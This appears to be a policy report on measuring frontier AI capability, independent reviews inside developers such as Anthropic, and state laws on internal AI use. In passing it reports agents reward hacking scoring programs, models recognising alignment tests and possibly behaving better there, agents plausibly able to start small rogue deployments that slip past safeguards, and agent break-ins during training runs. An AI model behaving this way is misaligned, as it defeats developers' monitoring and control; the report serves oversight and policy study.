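The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

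The people METR hires also know less about each task than an employee would. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, so a two-hour task in its tests might take an experienced team member much less time.

Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the ones it flags. If an agent passes six of ten long tasks but cheats on two of the six, its success rate is 60% if METR counts the cheats as successes, 50% if it drops those two tasks, and 40% if it counts them as failures. The same runs could therefore give an agent near the middle of the curve three quite different time horizons.

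In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its test suite, with 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that release. METR corrected a modelling mistake in its estimates in March. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, wrote just after the correction.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | High end ÷ low end |
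|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

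### What happens when a test runs out of hard tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

In an interview quoted by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. The 14.5-hour figure predates METR's March correction. One task could therefore have determined whether a legal duty that began at ten hours applied to the model.

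A regulator could avoid some of this noise by requiring the low end of the interval to pass the threshold, but the warning would come later. With a threshold of eight hours, the point estimate for Opus 4.6 would have triggered the warning, but its low end of 5.3 hours would not. A saturated suite makes the delay worse because the interval widens in both directions as models improve. Such a suite can still show that a model has passed a fairly low threshold, but it can't reliably support a second one at, say, 40 hours, where a regulator might want stronger safeguards to begin.

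Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Ten such tasks with three attempts each would cost $240,000. A government could easily afford that, but few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. As of January, METR had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

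Errors in these estimates affect a fixed threshold much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's January estimate is that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress, so a trigger set at a fixed number of hours could fire about five months early or late.

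Equal multiples of task length may not reflect equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Today's models are far beyond the two-to-30-minute range, so this matters mainly to people who use the earlier part of the trend to predict when models will cross a threshold.

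### Who can test, and when

Mythos Preview shows how much the timing of a capability trigger depends on who runs the test. The table lists the known dates for the model and, for each, the kind of trigger that could first have fired then, assuming the model scored above the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Trigger that could fire |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Anthropic prepares to give staff an early version | Test required before internal use |
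| 24 February | Staff start using it | Report of internal use, if the law requires one |
| By 7 April | Selected customers have access | Test required before release |
| 8 May | METR adds an early version to its public chart | Rule based on published outside tests |
| June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, the nearest public equivalent | None yet, but a count of public users can begin |
| Later | Enough people use Fable 5 | Adoption threshold |

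METR published its estimate about ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got the model. That was still earlier than any count of public users could have been, but a developer could have run its own test before its staff started using the model. METR publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and the work usually takes at least one or two weeks. It also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as lacking estimates.

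Tests of released models can still give early notice of what later happens inside developers. METR added its estimate for Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February, more than three months before the running time of OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers' working time. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model, so the estimate was only indirect evidence about OpenAI, but a regulator could reasonably have asked every leading developer about internal use that week.

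A regulator could also set the threshold lower to allow for models that outsiders cannot test. If horizons double every 131 days, a model six weeks ahead of the public one has a horizon about 1.25 times as long, and a model six months ahead has one about 2.6 times as long. To catch an internal model with a 16-hour horizon and a six-month lead, the regulator would have to set the threshold for public models at about six hours. This works only if internal models follow the same trend as public ones, and they may not. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can miss an acceleration that appears once internal models are included.

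Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's investigation drew on scores for unreleased models, and its best guess was that the pace had roughly doubled by October. Cotra, in a passage quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

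Such a threshold, like other measures of results, gives later warning than a capability evaluation because a developer can cross it only after agents have sped up the research.

METR (2026) considered both kinds of evidence when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. It assessed whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access for its tests, which included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

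Even a good test at that stage would not have covered Anthropic's best model. According to The Indian Express, the company had finished training a model called Model 2 in July. It was still unreleased in November, and Rodriguez reports that it was better than anything the public had seen.

Testing models before internal use would close this gap, as METR argued in January 2025. Developers already do some such testing, such as Anthropic's alignment review of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's alignment evaluation. But both check how a model behaves. A trigger for heavy internal use would require testing how much research the model can do, also before internal use.

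### From test scores to useful work

A model that does well on tests may be less useful at work. METR asked software project maintainers to judge code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original 2025 data, no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the longer tasks, which most closely resemble real work.

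Newer models have improved a great deal, but unevenly. METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Progress is still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

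Epoch AI similarly tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. In OpenAI's October results, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

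An experiment can measure the gain from AI more directly, by timing people with and without it. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect and a slowdown. In February, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal because too many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

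One participant admitted to avoiding submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has two such tasks and eight five-hour tasks where AI makes no difference. The ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the programmer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the experiment shows no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

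The refusals may be the most informative result for detecting heavy use of agents, because people who give up paid work rather than do without a tool probably depend on it. But the experiment could not measure these people's gains, which matter most for AI research.

Surveys can include such people, but they rely on people's own estimates of their productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed and value separately, since AI can save a researcher a week on a chart that adds little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions.

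On one of these questions, respondents estimated the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, an increase of about half in reported value. Over roughly the same period, METR's longest measured time horizon grew about twelvefold, from about one hour to about 12. There is no reason to expect the two to rise at the same rate, and a regulator should not treat growth in a time horizon as growth in a developer's output.

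Even the survey's modest figures may be too high. In the early 2025 experiment, programmers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR examined seven survey respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

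METR suggested that AI companies run surveys like this one internally, with careful questions about value, and prioritize responses from managers or productivity researchers over those from the people doing the work. Such a survey could show how much a developer gains from its agents, which no test of the model can. But the developer would have to run the survey and publish the answers.

### What a score leaves out

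A capability score does not show how heavily a developer uses a model or what it lets the model do. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. That was 62% more than in September and about four times the August figure. At the 90th percentile, daily use more than doubled in a month to $23,000. Better models may explain part of the rise, but capability tests could not have measured it.

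Information about agents' permissions has to come from surveys or disclosure instead. METR's survey asked people what they allow their agents to do, how they review the agents' work, and whether agents had taken harmful actions and tried to hide them. METR had not analysed most of those answers when it published the results.

Alignment tests could in theory fill some of the gaps in capability tests by showing how an agent would behave with wide permissions. But METR's *Notes* describe research by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the situation looks fake. An agent that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than it does at work, so developers also need to watch what agents do on real tasks.

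### False alarms

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case that capability tests exaggerate. He uses an 80% success rate and compares forecasts based on test scores with what OpenAI and Google have reported about agents inside their own companies. On real tasks, he finds, agents reach 80% only for work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts are 33 and 41 times as long. People at METR had expected some gap, since an expert who knows a project works faster than a hired stranger, but they had estimated it at no more than tenfold. (The figure for OpenAI includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, which makes it higher than what the company reported.)

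Naam is right that a long time horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a developer can leave an agent alone for a day. A trigger based on that assumption would raise false alarms. He also argues that the gap between test horizons and real-world horizons is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, a test threshold that seems sensible today will overstate real-world autonomy more each year.

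The charge is weaker against a trigger meant to detect heavy internal use. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for three times as many hours as its researchers worked, and spending on them rose steeply over the following months. By Naam's estimate, agents at the time could reliably do only 16 minutes of work, where "reliably" means an 80% success rate. This fits the first formula in this section, because researchers who check the results can gain from agents that fail most of the time. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of somewhat under three hours, about ten times Naam's figure. The 50% horizon is better for predicting when staff will start using agents heavily, and the 80% horizon is better for predicting when they can stop checking the results.

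Forecasts have also been too low. In January, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Even after METR corrected that figure to about 12 hours in March, Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

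The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger requires. If crossing eight hours means a developer must tell a regulator how many agents it runs and what they are allowed to change, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If the developer must stop training, it could lose months of work. An estimate that moves from eight hours to 20 because of a single task is far too weak a basis for stopping training.

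## Independent reviews carried out inside developers

Reviewers with access to a developer's records can see how heavily it uses its agents and check what it reports about them. In 2026, several developers let METR attempt such reviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it model access and free tokens. Its reviews that year ranged from reading a single document to working with a company's internal data for eleven weeks.

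### Four companies in one month

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess regularly whether the AI industry poses a near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR would examine each company as a whole and combine the results in a public report. Most outside testing covers one model at a time, usually around its release. If a developer's agents run on three models and it releases only one, a reviewer who waits for releases will miss the other two.

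The pilot was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR also drew on a separate exercise inside Anthropic in which testers looked for weaknesses as an attacker would.

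METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

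The finding about opportunity is the most informative about internal use. Whether an attempt could succeed depends on what permissions staff give agents and how closely staff watch them, so the same model could be safe at one company and risky at another. Stix and colleagues had to speculate when they wrote about agents' permissions in April 2025, but a year later METR could base its judgment on information supplied by four companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its report is little help in identifying which one supervises its agents least.

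The companies kept some control over the process. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company dropped out. Companies could also have their non-public information removed from the report, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. A commenter on METR's post replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

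The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal that summer support METR's view that agents could get past a developer's safeguards. The agents were working in training runs or tests that OpenAI itself had started, so the break-ins don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment. The review ended in March, so it could not have covered either case.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large review covered a single company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

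The reviewers held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's own list, which thezvi quotes, also includes headcount, computing power for training, staff surveys, the amount of code teams produced, and spending over time on running agents. The spending figures are almost exactly what outsiders lack when they try to trace internal use through revenue or chips. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

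METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

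The result depends partly on which models METR compares Anthropic's with. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Suppose that in the earlier period the best models from any developer gained 13.5 points a year, while Anthropic's gained 10. Anthropic's present 19 points a year would then be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but 1.4 times the industry's.

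METR sees two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make comparing them misleading.

Rodriguez describes another way to reach the same 1.4, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If 5 of the 19 points in the example came from a jump, the remaining 14 would be 1.4 times the old rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of its analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but his answer is frustrating for readers, who can see only the scores.

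METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but they don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

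The evidence METR could publish for the 80% figure is fairly soft. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal, and one said the team found some promising ideas only because people could give Claude ten at once and see which worked. Most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than doing research alone, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

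METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes make its current view less certain and suggest that a quicker review with less data could easily have reached a different conclusion.

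All of these findings concern "well-specified" tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR acknowledges that messier work may not have sped up as much. But test scores can also miss progress. METR noted that models' scores in mathematics had not accelerated much, even though AI was by then solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Why public models showed less

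Outsiders had access to some of the same benchmarks and could plot Claude models' scores by release date. According to thezvi, one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He was sceptical of that argument but considered it valid.

Distinguishing a single jump from a lasting acceleration requires models from well after the jump. On the invented index, if progress continued at 10 points a year with a one-off jump of 5, the total gain between October 2025 and June 2026 would be 11.7 points. If it continued at 19 points a year with no jump, the gain would be 12.7. Benchmarks are too noisy to separate the two. By October 2026 the gains would be 15 and 19 points, which are much easier to tell apart.

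Anthropic had later models that it had not released. According to The Indian Express, besides Model 2, it had finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than anything the public had seen. According to thezvi, the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

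Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used the public data to check METR's result. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. But public scores describe internal progress only up to the most recent release, and the release gap hides the months when an acceleration is most visible. Also, even with perfect benchmark data for every Claude model, a rival's engineer could not have worked out how much of the improvement came from Anthropic's agents.

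### Checking Anthropic's own reports

METR's other reviews tested claims that Anthropic had already made. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, with evidence, that the chance of catastrophe from its models is low. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Model 2 as well as Mythos 5, so it was not limited to models that customers could use. The report claims, as premise 1 of its risk analysis, that for several kinds of misalignment, internal use of the models is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm than customers' use.

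In the February report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and thought the evidence inadequate. Besides criticizing the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

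METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR's own tests supported it, and in the months since release nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The second reason would not apply if Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal, because no outsider could have reported this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

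By August, the disagreement was over how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said that AI made the work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. The private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

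METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit a speedup of 1.2, so readers could not tell that Anthropic's estimate was so close to the threshold at which the company had promised stronger safeguards.

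In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

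The table puts Anthropic's statements in date order, with METR's later response to each.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | May: the conclusion is right, but the evidence is inadequate |
| August, public version | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast | November: the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
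| August, private version | A speedup of more than two is plausible | November: one indicator implies 1.97 |
| September | There has been no sustained twofold acceleration | November: progress in October was about twice as fast as before |
| November | The company has crossed its own threshold | None yet |

Anthropic's September statement doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because METR assessed the situation in October and included models that Anthropic had just finished training. The word "sustained" is also consistent with a pace that had recently reached two.

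The November statement came in the documents for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The company filed them publicly on 26 October and amended them on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The amendment added text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Rodriguez, writing after METR's report, found that Anthropic said in its latest filing that it had crossed its threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

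It is less clear whether METR's own figures put Anthropic past the threshold, which concerns acceleration caused by AI. If the pace is 1.9 and would be about 1.2 without AI, then AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the pace is 3, the top of METR's range, AI more than doubles it. These estimates are probably too low because they leave out whatever help Anthropic already had from AI before October 2025. With this much uncertainty, a threshold of exactly two is of limited use by itself, because a company could be just below or just above it for months without anyone being able to tell.

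### What Anthropic held back

METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Parts of the table were difficult to write because a clear description of a redacted item might have revealed the item itself.

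Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off.

The safety reason for the redactions is plausible. If METR had found that a particular way of using agents produced most of the gain, publishing that finding could speed up every competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose explains a given redaction.

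METR said that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that METR and Anthropic researchers are unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for questions this important. METR's team also had some disagreements, and readers can't see the evidence that would help them take a side.

There are some reasons to trust METR here, though they don't replace the evidence. According to thezvi, its team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found. Rodriguez reports that Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a much smaller speedup, said the report showed he had been seriously wrong. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. Anthropic did not dispute the finding that it might have crossed its own threshold, although it had an obvious interest in doing so.

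Redaction has not always been this heavy. The table compares three of METR's reviews, including the short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Review | Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | What companies could do | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | 19 May | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Leave silently, or withhold their own non-public information | Some supporting detail |
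| Misalignment review | 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment | 5 November | Internal scores, spending, surveys and interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, although that was the review it had the most power over. It removed the most from the assessment for which it had given the deepest access. An unredacted review may therefore be a shallow one, because a company has little to redact from a review that contains few of its secrets.

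Outsiders can check the evidence even if it isn't published. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agreed that legislators should see the full report. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap for rivals is much weaker when the reader is an official bound to secrecy. Redactions also matter less if a reviewer only has to report whether a company has crossed a threshold, since METR was free to publish its conclusions, but they matter much more to a researcher who wants to know whether those conclusions are right.

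### Who gets in, and how often

The November assessment covers only Anthropic, which invited METR voluntarily. No outside reviewer has made the same measurement at OpenAI or Google, so it is unclear whether progress has also doubled there or whether Anthropic is unusual. The pilot covered four companies in less depth and did not include developers such as xAI and those in China.

The number of reviewers does not seem to be the main obstacle. The review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at four companies every quarter would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or the work of ten people. Anthropic's staff also spent a lot of time on the project, and METR considered the two who worked with it most closely to be Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject. A less willing company could slow a review down by assigning less knowledgeable staff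 to it.

The gaps between reviews may be a bigger problem. Almost five months passed between the end of the pilot's window and the start of METR's work at Anthropic. During that time, both OpenAI break-ins happened and OpenAI researchers' spending on agents began to rise steeply. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026, but even with two reviews a year, internal use could change a great deal between them.

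Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company continuously, could shorten these gaps. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in his September essay, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that this is the one part of Amodei's proposal that Anthropic intends to carry out alone, leaving the rest until the whole industry agrees. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

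McCandlish said that METR's assessment had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it. The October review of misalignment was not part of the new arrangement either. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators, and they expected different terms for future work.

An evaluator who is present every week could notice that agents had gained permission to merge code without approval, or that their number had doubled since the previous month. Whether and when the public learned of this would depend on what the evaluator was allowed to publish. Under the redaction terms of the November assessment, an embedded evaluator could know much more than METR did and still have to omit most of it from the published report. Unless a law requires the audit, the company can also ask the evaluator to leave.

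Anthropic's promised analysis of its own progress will also cover how the company stands against its safety policy and its new security measures. If the analysis includes the figures for spending on agents that METR saw, or a few of the redacted results in a less revealing form, outsiders could begin to check METR's estimate.

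## Laws that require developers to report internal use

A developer can redact a voluntary review or decline to invite the reviewers back, but it has less choice about a legal duty. By December 2026, three American states had passed laws that explicitly mention internal use. California's already applies, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that built it.

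### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The main duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

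The computing test suits internal use because a company can meet it months before it releases anything. The revenue test, however, measures external adoption. A company that was funded by investors and sold nothing would not count as "large" however many agents it ran, so it would not have to report to the state on its internal use. This makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million, but it could matter for a new company that kept its models to itself.

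The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from a developer's own use of a model counts. Faster AI research doesn't count by itself, but it could lead to harms that do.

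A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it handles these risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked this last requirement to growing concern about AI systems that evade the controls meant to govern them.

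The law sets no particular standard for any of this, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But it makes the framework binding, so the state can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own rules, which gives developers a reason to write vague rules.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. They don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

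Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain, so a summary could comply without mentioning how many agents the company runs or what they have permission to change.

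The public has no right to read these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

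Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the California Public Records Act. Kwon and Casper write that the office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. But the clause they cite mentions only incident reports and reports from employees, not internal-use summaries, so the legislators who created the reporting duty may never see them.

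A developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and the state's reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm that has happened, as well as loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if someone is hurt or killed. An incident without actual harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins caused no known injuries, so they would probably qualify only under the deception clause, if at all.

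SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on its response.

An engineer who works with the agents all day may be outside this group. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's general labour law still protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53. That law doesn't clearly protect an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful use of agents.

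Employees covered by the whistleblower rules can sue a company that retaliates against them. Only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for breaches of the publishing and reporting duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI was spending every two days on reviewing its old agent runs.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act refers to internal use in nearly the same words as California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the Act's original text, uses California's definitions of a frontier developer and of catastrophic risk. It requires developers to send the same quarterly summaries to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

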